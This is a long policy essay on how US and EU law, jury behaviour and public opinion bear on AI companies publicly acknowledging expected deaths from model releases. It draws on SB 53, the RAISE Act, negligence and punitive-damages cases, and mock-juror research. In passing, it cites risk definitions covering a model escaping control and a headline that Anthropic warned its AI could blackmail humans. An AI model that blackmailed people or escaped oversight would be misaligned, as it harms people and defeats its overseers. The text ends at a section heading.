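California's SB 53, which the law firm Goodwin (2025) calls the first US law on the safety of the most advanced AI models, took effect on 1 January 2026. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escapes its developer's or user's control, or carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

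SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk requires a "single incident", so it does not cover a release that a company expects to kill 2,000 people through many small attacks, none of which kills or seriously injures more than 50. A 0.2% chance of a pandemic that kills a million people has the same expected toll and probably counts, although no court has said how likely a risk must be to be "material".

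The definition excludes information a model provides if people can find it in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. A company can therefore discount what an attacker could learn from a textbook, but not what he could learn from a rival's chatbot. This is an obstacle for a company that wants to report only the risk it adds to what rivals already offer.

SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps they took to comply with the framework. They don't have to estimate deaths, and if a developer does so as part of its assessment, it's unclear whether the summary must include the number.

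The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A company that privately expected 1,000 deaths from a possible pandemic could be breaking the law if it called the risk negligible. The exception makes publishing a forecast less legally risky, because an honest and reasonable estimate does not become illegal if it proves wrong.

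Developers may remove material from these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law, but not because they fear a lawsuit. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and approved a substantial amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Developers will have to publish a report before or when they release a new model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). They will have to report a serious safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Large developers will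 also have to send the state confidential quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to PolicyRisk.

### The European Code of Practice

The European Union comes closest to requiring the calculation Greenblatt asked for, though the results would mostly stay private. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, including loss of control and help with biological weapons. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

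Companies that follow the safety chapter estimate, in numbers or words, the probability and severity of harm from each systemic risk. They then decide whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria they set in advance with a margin for error, and go ahead only if it is. Their report to the EU's AI Office must justify that decision in detail and describe the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

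The public sees much less than regulators do, because companies publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They may also leave out commercially sensitive information or anything that would weaken their safeguards. A regulator in Brussels could therefore read a company's probability estimates and its reasons for going ahead, while the people at risk saw only a general description.

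The table compares these rules with the four parts of a full acknowledgement.

| Disclosure | California, and New York from 2027 | EU Code of Practice | US securities law |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model crossed a threshold | Public summary of assessment results | Detailed report to the regulator; public summary where necessary | Only if important to investors |
| A safeguard is missing | No misleading statement about safeguards or compliance | Safeguards described to the regulator | Only if important to investors |
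| Expected deaths | Not required | Probability and severity estimated, in numbers or words | Not required as such |
| Reasons for release | Required for changes to the framework, but not for each release | Detailed justification to the regulator | Not required as such |

The penalties differ greatly. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, or about $1 million every 16 minutes. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3% would be about $1 billion, based on thezvi's figure of $35 billion in revenue for the year to September.

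### Secrecy rules and contracts

An acknowledgement might also reveal information that the company must keep secret. American export controls cover certain technical information as well as goods. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export rules to bar foreign nationals from accessing Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that Anthropic took both models offline. The department lifted the restrictions later that month. The order restricted access to the models but did not stop Anthropic from discussing their dangers.

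Classified information is a more serious obstacle. A company that tests its models with government weapons experts may learn facts it cannot repeat, and its estimate may depend on them. The Atomic Energy Act can even restrict information about nuclear weapon design that a private person worked out without government help. In 1979 the government tried to use that law to stop *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the courts reached a final decision.

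A company may also have promised confidentiality to a customer or a government agency. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency, so an agency could weaken the public's right to information by requiring secrecy in its contract.

In most cases these rules would restrict supporting detail but let the company publish a total. Nobody could learn how a weapon works from the statement "We expect about 1,000 deaths a year across all threats". But if almost the whole figure came from one classified finding, publishing even the total might reveal too much.

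Securities rules restrict what a company can say before a share offering, so that it cannot promote the shares before investors have a prospectus. Anthropic's announcement that it had filed a confidential draft registration statement was two short paragraphs long and cited the rule that limits such notices. Another rule protects factual information that a private company regularly gives its customers, but not forecasts, so it would not cover an estimate of deaths.

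The restriction is less severe in practice than it sounds. Lawyers were already working on Anthropic's listing by 10 September 2026, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), a partly satirical column on how they might word the risk of ending civilisation. On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay of nearly 4,000 words calling for slower AI development. An estimate of deaths would be an unusual way to promote shares, although a regulator might be suspicious if the estimate mainly advertised the model's power.

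Officials can also punish a company for a legal statement without using any disclosure law, so legal review can't rule out this risk. Anthropic told investors that its public positions on AI safety and regulation could lead to investigations, selective enforcement, unfavourable treatment in government purchasing and visa decisions that affect its staff, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*.

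### Negligence and the missing safeguard

The greatest legal danger comes from people injured in an attack, or their families. They could argue that the company was negligent, meaning that it failed to take reasonable care. The best-known formula for reasonable care comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank with nobody on board to look after it. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the loss (L) and the burden of taking precautions (B). Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

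B < P × L

Suppose an AI company expects 1,000 deaths from a release, and a classifier that needs two more months of work would cut this to 100. If a life is worth $10 million, the classifier would prevent

900 × $10 million = $9 billion in expected harm

Suppose the delay would cost $3 billion, including the harm to patients waiting for new treatments. Leaving out the classifier is negligent, because the delay would cost less than the classifier's $9 billion benefit. But if the classifier would prevent only 100 deaths, its benefit is $1 billion and the company may reasonably leave it out, even though the company still expects 1,000 people to die.

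To prove negligence, a victim's lawyer needs to know how many of the expected deaths a practical precaution would have prevented, not just the total. An admission that a particular safeguard is missing, with an estimate of its effect, is therefore stronger evidence of fault than a high total. The company's reasons for releasing the model could help its defence, because courts can weigh the social value of an activity against its risks. Avoiding lost sales is a weaker reason, since revenue that goes to a rival is not a loss to society.

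The Hand formula has influenced judges and scholars more than it has influenced jury instructions. Jurors usually hear only that a company must take reasonable care, so they may not accept a calculation that satisfies the formula. Lawyers also remember the Pinto and General Motors cases, in which injured people used the carmakers' own cost figures against them.

Under federal and most state rules of evidence, an injured person can use a company's own statement as evidence against it. A judge may exclude the statement if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as evidence. Federal courts also do not let plaintiffs prove negligence by showing that a defendant improved its safety after an injury, because defendants might otherwise be afraid to make improvements. But that rule does not protect a company that admits before an attack that a safeguard is missing.

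Anthropic's prospectus warns that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation", as Chakravorti notes. Its executives have continued to make such statements. In September 2025 Amodei put the chance that AI would go "really, really badly" at 25%, according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. He was talking about AI in general, so his figure would be less useful to a victim of a particular attack than an estimate for the model the attacker used.

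### Punitive damages

Punitive damages punish the defendant rather than compensate the victim. In California a jury may award them for despicable conduct carried out with "willful and conscious disregard of the rights or safety of others", among other grounds. The victim needs clear and convincing evidence, and must generally show that a senior person in the company committed or approved the conduct.

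An acknowledgement signed by the chief executive would prove that senior people knew about the danger, but not that they disregarded it, and the company could point to the safeguards it installed and the lives it expected to save. California courts have also required awareness of *probable* dangerous consequences. A company that expects many small attacks knows that people will probably die, while one that sees a 0.2% chance of a pandemic can say that deaths were improbable. No court has applied the test to an AI company in either position.

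The US Constitution limits punitive awards. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said few punitive awards more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional. Four years later it held that a jury may not punish a defendant directly for harming people outside the lawsuit. A family suing over one death therefore could not collect punitive damages for all 1,000 deaths the company forecast, though jurors could consider the danger to others when deciding how badly the company had behaved.

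If a small attack killed 50 people, compensation at $10 million each would come to $500 million, and punitive damages at the nine-to-one ratio would add $4.5 billion. Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, so it could pay. If a pandemic killed a million people, compensation alone would bankrupt the company. A legal department that wants to protect the company's money therefore has most reason to worry about attacks the company would survive, even though most of the expected deaths may come from a catastrophe that would bankrupt it.

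### When someone else commits the crime

The company would argue that the attacker caused the deaths. American courts often accept that a later crime relieves an earlier wrongdoer of responsibility, but they make a well-established exception when the earlier conduct was negligent because it risked that crime. For example, a locksmith who carelessly gives a stranger the key to someone's house can still be held responsible if the stranger burgles it. A company that had published a forecast of attacks would find it very hard to claim that it could not have foreseen one.

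Foreseeing misuse doesn't by itself make a company an accomplice. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected a claim that social media companies, knowing the Islamic State used their services, had aided one of its terrorist attacks. In 2025 it also rejected Mexico's claim that American gunmakers had aided the traffickers who supplied its drug cartels. These decisions weaken the argument that admitting expected misuse would mean admitting complicity, but they don't settle whether an AI company was negligent under state law.

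The victim must also show that the model made a difference, and the company's own estimate of uplift could be decisive. In the earlier example, the model raises an attacker's chance of success from 1 in 100,000 to 6 in 100,000. Five of every six successful attacks would have failed without the model, so the probability that a given attack needed it is 83%. Civil courts generally require only a probability above 50%. If the model instead raised the chance from 5 in 100,000 to 6 in 100,000, the probability would be 17%, and the victim would need other evidence, such as a record of what the attacker asked.

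If a rival's model would have helped just as much, the company can argue that the attack would have happened anyway. The company's lawyers therefore have a reason to prefer publishing the marginal risk, since a low figure supports this defence, whereas an absolute estimate that shows large uplift supports the victim's case.

Legislators have disagreed about how direct the connection between a developer's activities and the harm must be. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, New York's original bill covered harm only if it was a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, a narrower standard than California's. European victims may find it easier to get compensation under a directive that makes manufacturers liable for injuries from defective software, including AI, even without negligence. EU countries had to apply it to products placed on the market after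 9 December 2026. A manufacturer owes the victim the same amount even if a third party also contributed to the harm. No court has yet decided whether a model with a missing safeguard is defective under the directive.

IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* reports that Anthropic told investors that, for AI in general, it is unsettled how legal doctrines based on human decision-making apply when an automated system injures someone. A lawyer advising a company on acknowledging expected deaths has to allow for the possibility that it might lose on arguments nobody has tried in court.

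### Why silence is not safe

A company that follows legal advice not to publish its estimate may still have to hand it over in a lawsuit. In an American lawsuit, each side can demand the other's relevant documents, including emails, drafts and spreadsheets. A company can't withhold them on the ground that they incriminate it, because the constitutional privilege against self-incrimination protects only people. A company that destroys them once it expects a lawsuit can face severe penalties. A victim's lawyer would ask early on for any rough damage estimates of the kind Anthropic says it sometimes makes.

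Companies sometimes try to protect sensitive work from disclosure by having lawyers commission it. Confidential communications made to obtain legal advice are generally privileged, but the underlying facts are not. An estimate that executives used to decide on a release date looks like an ordinary business document, even if a lawyer commissioned it.

Employees can also disclose the estimate. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the risk of serious incidents if they tell the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. That provision doesn't protect them if they go to a newspaper. New York's final law omits whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

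The value of silence therefore depends on what happens after the release. If the model contributes to a deadly attack, victims will probably sue and obtain the estimate. The company will then have to explain both the deaths and why it hid the estimate, and the concealment could itself support punitive damages. If no attack occurs, silence avoids bad publicity, regulators' questions and weak lawsuits. Because a company usually thinks an attack unlikely, a lawyer may still reasonably conclude that silence costs less on average, but that doesn't mean no lawyer could approve the statement.

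A company could also avoid creating the evidence by never estimating the deaths. This offers limited protection, because a company can be negligent about dangers it should reasonably have discovered as well as those it knew about. But conscious disregard is harder to prove without an estimate, and compensation alone costs far less than compensation with punitive damages. The law therefore gives companies some reason not to estimate the deaths.

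### Admitting a breach

A company can acknowledge expected deaths without confessing to an illegal release. SB 53 does not limit how many deaths a developer may expect, and under the European Code companies set their own criteria for acceptable risk. A company whose framework allowed a release expected to kill 1,000 people could disclose that estimate without admitting a breach of the framework.

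Greenblatt's proposal mostly concerns companies that exceed their own limits. SB 53 makes it a violation for a large developer not to follow its own framework, and OpenAI's framework rules out deployment when the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. If OpenAI announced that a model's remaining risk exceeded those levels and released it anyway, it would be admitting that it had broken its framework, and an honest justification would not undo the breach. Under the European Code, a company that found a systemic risk unacceptable would have to reduce the risk before going ahead, or restrict, withhold or withdraw the model.

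The California penalty is too small to deter a large company by itself, but a victim's lawsuit could have more serious consequences. California courts presume negligence when someone breaks a law meant to prevent the kind of injury that followed and to protect people like the victim. A victim could argue that SB 53 is such a law because it aims to prevent catastrophes. The company would reply that the law is mainly about publishing information. Neither argument appears to have reached a court.

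The company can avoid this problem by changing its framework before the release. SB 53 then requires it to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company that raised its limit on 1 March and released the model on 2 March could wait until 31 March to explain the change. It would still have to publish its risk summaries on the release date, and they could not be misleading. The law therefore requires part of what Greenblatt wanted, an explanation for the weaker policy, but the explanation may come too late for anyone to object.

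Enforcing companies' own promises also gives them a reason to promise less, since a framework with few commitments is hard to break. thezvi argues that version 3 of Anthropic's policy, under which the company judges its own case for release, contains almost no meaningful commitments about releases. Whatever its effect on safety, such a policy would let Anthropic report a high risk without admitting to a breach, whereas a company with a firm limit would incriminate itself by reporting the same facts.

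The RAISE Act, as the New York legislature first passed it, prohibited large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A company that published a high estimate might therefore have been admitting to an illegal release, even if its own framework allowed it. The 2026 amendment replaced this prohibition with an approach closer to California's. This makes acknowledgement legally easier, but it also removed a rule that might have stopped the release.

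### Legal changes that would make candour easier

Legislators could stop injured people from using an acknowledgement as evidence. American road safety law is a good precedent. Congress wanted local authorities to identify their most dangerous roads, and the authorities feared that injured drivers would use the lists against them. A federal law now keeps information compiled for this purpose out of court, and the Supreme Court upheld it in *Pierce County v. Guillen* (2003). Drivers can still sue, and they can use information that an authority collected for other reasons.

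A similar rule for AI could protect the published estimate but let victims use the company's emails, test results and other records. However, the estimate may be the best evidence that the company knew the risk. If the protection also covered the work behind the estimate, a company could hide incriminating documents from a jury by attaching them to its acknowledgement. If it covered only the published words, lawyers might still advise silence, because victims could learn from the statement what to look for.

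Another approach would protect a company from punitive damages if it published a complete and honest estimate of expected deaths before release. The company would still have to compensate people for injuries its negligence caused, but it would not risk extra punishment for the knowledge its estimate revealed. This would reduce the advantage of not estimating deaths. But it would also make it cheaper to release a model despite knowing the risk, and the people who lost part of their claim would not necessarily be those who benefited from the honesty. Legislators could withhold the protection from companies that left out a safeguard whose benefit plainly exceeded its cost.

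Some proposed laws would give AI developers legal protection in exchange for disclosure. A bill that Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025 would shield developers from certain lawsuits over the use of their products by professionals such as doctors and lawyers, if the developers published specified information about their models. The bill would do little for the victims or the developer after a terrorist attack, and publishing technical documents is different from admitting expected deaths, but it shows that legislators are willing to consider this kind of exchange.

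Securities law offers a more cautious precedent. Since 1995 federal law has protected public companies from some investor lawsuits over forecasts that come with meaningful warnings. Congress excluded initial public offerings, so Anthropic could not rely on this protection for its prospectus. Extending the protection to forecasts of deaths would shield companies only from lawsuits by investors, and companies might respond with pages of standard warnings that reveal little about any particular model.

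Confidential reporting to an agency would avoid the headlines and much of the risk that a company's statements are used against it in court. California already exempts summaries about the internal use of models from its public records law. That exemption stops journalists from obtaining the summaries through a records request, but it doesn't necessarily stop a victim's lawyer from obtaining the company's own copy. A law would have to protect the reports in court as well, and the public would then depend on the agency to act on them.

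Even with these changes, a company that acknowledged exceeding its own limit would be admitting a breach unless legislators also allowed declared exceptions. A company could apply for an exception, give the regulator its estimate of deaths and its reasons, and publish them if the regulator agreed. Admitting the excess would then be part of following the law. However, companies might come to treat exceptions as routine, and a regulator without technical staff would struggle to refuse them. The regulator would also share the blame for any deaths, which might make it as reluctant as the company's lawyers to publish the estimate.

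A state law could give companies only limited reassurance. A California rule of evidence would not bind a court in New York, and even an act of Congress would not bind a court in Paris. A pandemic would have victims in many countries, so a cautious lawyer would have to consider how the least sympathetic of those countries' courts would treat the acknowledgement.

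## How jurors and the public react when a company has weighed lives

Company lawyers fear acknowledging expected deaths largely because jurors would read the estimate only after someone had died. The most famous cautionary example is a memo in which Ford put a price on people who burned to death in its vehicles. The memo was about a different problem from the Pinto's, though many people believe it explains why Ford sold that dangerous small car.

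### The Pinto memo

In 1972 a car rear-ended a Ford Pinto that had stopped on a California freeway, and the Pinto caught fire. The driver died and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, was badly burned. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.*, the jury awarded about $3.1 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The judge later cut the punitive award to $3.5 million.

The magazine feature Mother Jones' *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* (1977) reproduced the memo's sums. Ford's analysts considered a change costing $11 per vehicle and estimated that it would prevent 180 deaths, 180 serious burn injuries and 2,100 vehicle fires:

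benefit = 180 × $200,000 + 180 × $67,000 + 2,100 × $700 ≈ $49.5 million

cost = 12.5 million vehicles × $11 = $137.5 million

On these figures, the change would cost almost three times as much as its benefits were worth. But the memo dealt with fuel leaks in rollovers, whereas Grimshaw's car was struck from behind. Ford's analysts wrote the memo in 1973, after the crash, in response to a proposed federal safety rule. The 12.5 million vehicles were a year's sales for the whole American industry. The law professor Gary Schwartz concluded in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991) that the memo never had the influence on Ford's decisions that people attribute to it.

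The economist Viscusi (2015) makes a different criticism in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, that Ford's figure of $200,000 per life was far too low. That figure mostly reflected lost earnings, which measure a family's financial loss rather than what people would pay to avoid being killed. Economists usually estimate the latter from wages. If workers accept an extra $910 a year for a job with a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, 10,000 of them receive a total of $9.1 million for one expected death. US transport officials were using that figure in 2013, and it is roughly $1.7 million in 1973 dollars. With Ford's other numbers unchanged, any value above about $690,000 per life would have justified the change.

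Accounts differ on whether the Grimshaw jury saw the memo. Viscusi says lawyers used it in court to portray Ford as callous, while others say the judge excluded it. The jurors saw another Ford document, which recommended delaying better fuel-tank protection to save $20.9 million. The appeal court treated Ford's weighing of lives against profits as a reason to punish the company. Evidence of such weighing therefore hurt Ford, even if the popular story is wrong about which document the jury saw.

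### General Motors and the Ivey memo

Edward Ivey, an engineer at General Motors, wrote a similar memo, also in 1973. He valued each life at $200,000 and calculated that preventing every fatal fuel fire would be worth about $2.20 per new car. He added that a human life was beyond price and that no design could prevent every fire.

The memo resurfaced in 1999 in *Anderson v. General Motors*. A speeding drunk driver had hit a 1979 Chevrolet Malibu from behind, and the six people inside suffered severe burns. Their lawyers said GM could have moved the fuel tank away from the bumper for $8.59 per car. The jury awarded $107.6 million in compensation and $4.8 billion in punitive damages. The judge later reduced the punitive damages to about $1.1 billion.

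Viscusi calculates that if GM had valued a life at $7 million, preventing the fires would have been worth $77 per car, and moving the tank would have been an easy decision. Using that value would answer the jurors who thought GM had valued life too cheaply, but not the juror who objected to being treated as a statistic. It also would not satisfy another juror, who complained that the car was not as safe as GM could have made it. That juror would object to any estimate of expected deaths above zero.

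In an earlier case over GM pickup trucks, a jury awarded $101 million in punitive damages after hearing about the company's analysis of fuel fires. Jurors interviewed afterwards kept saying of GM that "they knew". An appeal court threw out the verdict, but the jurors' reaction is troubling for a company considering acknowledgement, because it would be stating publicly that it knew to expect deaths.

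These cases are a poor guide to how often such documents hurt companies. If a company fixes a car because of its analysis, there may never be a lawsuit to make the analysis public. Juries also seldom award punitive damages in product cases, and courts often reduce the largest awards.

The verdicts may still have changed how companies behave. In 2014 GM recalled millions of cars after faulty ignition switches caused at least 13 deaths. Its own 315-page investigation report mentioned no systematic study of the risk, and GM had told staff to avoid the word "defect". Viscusi thinks American carmakers had learned from the courts not to write such analyses. His evidence is mostly that no recent ones have surfaced, which could have other causes, including better secrecy. But his explanation fits the worry that an AI company would avoid estimating deaths for fear that the estimate would come out.

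### What mock jurors did

A trial involves grieving families, skilled lawyers and many pieces of evidence, so it is hard to say how much one memo mattered. Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, isolated the effect by giving 489 people eligible for jury service different versions of an invented case. In it, a carmaker had not made a $40 million change to an electrical system, or $400 per vehicle, that would have prevented ten expected deaths. People had died, and a court had already awarded $800,000 in compensation for each victim. Participants read standard jury instructions and decided whether to add punitive damages, and how much.

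In one version the company had done no analysis and thought any risk was insignificant. In the others it had weighed the cost of the change against the lives it would save, valuing each life at either the $800,000 that courts awarded or the $3 million that the federal road safety agency then used. The change cost $4 million per life saved, which was more than either value.

Viscusi (2002) added a follow-up with 206 people. One group read that an engineer had done an analysis that the company never used. The other read that similar analyses had led to stronger doors and other improvements, and that the company had chosen different changes that might save more lives for less money.

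| What the company had done | Favoured punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $800,000 | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $3 million | About the same | $10 million |
| Analysis by an engineer, not used | 89% | $3 million |
| Analysis, with its benefits for safety explained | 76% | $1 million |

According to the early summary of the 2000 study, doing an analysis also made punitive damages more likely, but Viscusi later reported no change in their frequency. The difference in award size is much clearer. The company that valued life most highly paid the most, even though it had followed the government's method.

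Viscusi suspects that the company's figure acted as an anchor, a number that pulls later judgements towards it. Jurors who wanted to teach the company to value life more would feel they had to exceed the figure it had used.

In the follow-up, which offers the fairest comparison, explaining the analysis cut the share of people favouring punitive damages from 89% to 76% and the median award from $3 million to $1 million. It is less clear that a company with a good explanation does better than one that did no analysis. The median awards were equal, and with about 100 people in each group, the difference in the share favouring punitive damages (76% with a good explanation, 85% with no analysis) could easily be chance.

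### Why they punished the company

The psychologist MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, accepted Viscusi's results but questioned his explanation. Viscusi had blamed hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was once we know it happened. But every participant knew that people had died, including those who read about a company that had done no analysis, so hindsight bias alone can't explain why the groups chose different awards. MacCoun thought ordinary people might simply disagree with economists about what deserves blame.

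When the company had done an analysis, it also had reason to expect ten deaths, whereas without one it thought the risk insignificant. Participants may have been punishing it for going ahead with that knowledge rather than for putting a price on life, and many people would find that reasonable. A company that acknowledged expected deaths would have the same knowledge, even if it never mentioned money.

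Experiments like these can show that a bias exists, but as MacCoun points out, they are unsuited to measuring its size in real trials. Participants read a short written case and decided alone, whereas real jurors hear the company's witnesses and deliberate together. Groups seem somewhat less prone to hindsight bias than individuals.

Having a judge decide instead of a jury might help a little. In *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, Viscusi compared nearly 500 potential jurors with a sample of state judges and found the judges less prone to mistaken beliefs about risk and less inclined to demand zero risk. MacCoun was doubtful, noting that a reanalysis of earlier work by Viscusi and a colleague found judges and jurors about equally susceptible to hindsight bias.

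Jurors in the same comparison made their worst errors in applying the rules of negligence when a large loss had been very unlikely. A pandemic started with an AI model's help would be such a loss. The company might truthfully have said before the release that the chance was 0.1%, but at a trial its lawyers would have to persuade jurors who had lived through the pandemic that the risk had once looked small.

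The people saved by the model would also be missing from the courtroom. In a 1990 case about an escalator's emergency stop button, Judge Frank Easterbrook wrote that an injured passenger appears before the jury as "a person, not a probability", while the people the button protects are invisible. A patient who lived because AI sped up a drug's discovery might not know that a particular release had saved her.

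Viscusi proposes protecting companies that value lives as the government does. If a safety measure failed the cost-benefit test, the company could show its analysis to the jury, but the victim's lawyers could not introduce it. If the measure passed and the company still left it out, the victim's lawyers could introduce the analysis. In the earlier example of the unfinished classifier, the proposal would protect the company if the classifier would prevent only 100 deaths, but not if it would prevent 900.

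### Money against lives, and lives against lives

Greenblatt asked companies to argue that a release was good on balance, and the company in the earlier example expects to save more people than it kills. Ford and GM weighed lives against money. Psychologists have found that people judge weighing lives against money quite differently from weighing lives against other lives.

*The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) distinguishes two kinds of trade-off. A taboo trade-off weighs something people hold sacred, such as a life, against money, while a tragic trade-off weighs one sacred thing against another. The researchers asked 228 people to judge a hospital director deciding whether to save a five-year-old boy who needed a liver transplant. In the taboo version, the transplant would cost $1 million that the hospital could spend on equipment and salaries. In the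 tragic version, the director had one liver and two dying boys.

Some participants read that Robert found the decision easy and made it quickly, and others read that he agonised over it for a long time. The table shows how outraged participants were, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Robert's choice | Quick and easy | Long and difficult |
|---|---|---|
| The money over Johnny | 5.1 | 5.7 |
| Johnny over the money | 1.5 | 3.4 |
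| The other boy over Johnny | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| Johnny over the other boy | 4.4 | 3.1 |

When Robert had to choose between two boys' lives, participants thought better of him for taking his time, and it hardly mattered which boy he saved. When he had to choose between Johnny's life and money, they thought worse of him for hesitating, even if he saved Johnny. They most wanted to punish him when he deliberated for a long time and then chose the money.

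An AI company would naturally want to show how carefully it made its decision. These results suggest that a long account of its deliberations would help the company if the public thought it had weighed lives against other lives, but hurt it if the public thought it had weighed lives against revenue. The company in the earlier example has weighed lives against both, since it expects to save lives and to earn money.

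*Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) reports that people often go along with a taboo trade-off when someone presents it as routine or tragic. Similarly, mock jurors were most lenient in the version of Viscusi's case where they were told that the company had spent its money on changes that might save more lives. Such a presentation would help a company with a good case, but it would also help one that rushed a release to beat a rival and looked for the medical benefits afterwards.

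Robert is also more sympathetic than an AI company, however the company presents its decision. He didn't make either boy ill and earned nothing from his choice, whereas the company would add to the danger and profit from the release.

Outrage also depends on who is judging. In another experiment by Tetlock and colleagues, politically active students judged deals such as buying votes or transplant organs. Socialists, liberals and conservatives were outraged, but libertarians barely minded. Jurors and customers in different places might react just as differently to the same acknowledgement.

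### Experiments with self-driving cars

In 2021 Julian De Freitas and Mina Cikara reported that people were more outraged when a self-driving car deliberately selected one kind of victim than when it killed indiscriminately. This was true even when the first car killed an elderly person instead of a child and the second killed a child, although most people would rather save the child. A deliberate policy can therefore add to the anger people feel about the death itself.

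An AI company deciding whether to release a model does not choose its victims in this way. But if it estimated that most of the deaths would occur in a particular group, people might see the decision as closer to choosing the victims. The company might attract less anger if everyone shared the danger equally, as they might in a pandemic.

Edmond Awad and colleagues reported in 2020 that when a human driver and an automated car shared control and both made mistakes, people blamed the driver more. This finding may not apply to an AI company whose model is used by a terrorist, because participants were judging a car crash and were not told of any forecast by the manufacturer. No published experiment appears to have asked people to judge an AI company that predicted deaths and released its model anyway.

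### Hospitals that admit their mistakes

The best evidence that candour can save money comes from medicine. Hospitals traditionally said little after a serious error and waited to see whether the patient sued. In 2001 the University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about errors, apologising and offering compensation when its own review found the care inadequate. It defended care it considered reasonable.

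Allen Kachalia and colleagues compared claims before and after the change, using records from 1995 to 2007. The rates below are monthly averages per 100,000 patient encounters.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New claims | 7.03 | 4.52 | −36% |
| Lawsuits | 2.13 | 0.75 | −65% |

The average time to resolve a claim also fell, and the hospital's total liability costs dropped by about 59%. But the study had no comparison group, and malpractice claims were falling across Michigan during part of this period, so the programme may not have caused all of the improvement. A later study of similar programmes in Massachusetts did use comparison hospitals. It found improvements in claims and legal costs at some participating hospitals, and no sign that openness had made liability worse.

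An apology alone may not prevent lawsuits. Michigan's patients also received an investigation and often money. Many American states have passed laws that stop patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence in court. In 2019 Benjamin McMichael, Lawrence Van Horn and Viscusi found that these laws did not substantially reduce claims against surgeons, and that other doctors became more likely to face a lawsuit. They suggested that an apology may alert patients to an error they would otherwise have missed.

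When a hospital discloses an error, it tells the person it injured about harm that it did not intend and that has already happened, and it can promise to prevent another error. An AI company acknowledging expected deaths would be telling the public about harm it had not yet caused, with no victim to compensate, while explaining why it planned to go ahead. If a surgeon told a patient before an operation that he had skipped a standard precaution to stay on schedule, the patient would probably find another surgeon.

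Michigan's results are more relevant to failures a company has already corrected, such as the eleven months in which Anthropic's contractors used its models without biological filters. They also suggest that a company should plan its response to an attack. If it had acknowledged the risk in advance, it could investigate quickly, tell the victims what its model had contributed and offer compensation without waiting for a lawsuit. Whether this would reduce its costs is unknown, but an early settlement would keep the estimate from a jury.

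### What people want AI companies to tell them

Americans strongly support outside control of AI, according to a survey of 3,128 adults that Gallup conducted with the Special Competitive Studies Project in spring 2025. When asked to choose, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules. About seven in ten wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety.

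In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed about 3,500 people in late 2024. Around 88% thought it important that the government or regulators, not only companies, be able to stop the use of an AI product that poses a risk of serious harm to the public.

We can learn little about Greenblatt's proposal from these answers. Neither question involved an estimate of deaths, a missing safeguard or the possibility that publicity would attract attackers. People readily support more safety when a survey question attaches few drawbacks to it. The British answer also suggests that many people who read an acknowledgement would want the release stopped, and might not give the company much credit for its honesty.

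A more useful survey would describe a particular release. It could tell some respondents that the company expects 1,000 deaths, and others that there is a 0.1% chance of an outbreak killing a million people but that the most likely toll is zero. Both descriptions give the same expected number of deaths. If the answers differed greatly, a company could win or lose public support through its choice of wording, and regulators would have good reason to prescribe a format.

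### What to expect from an advance statement

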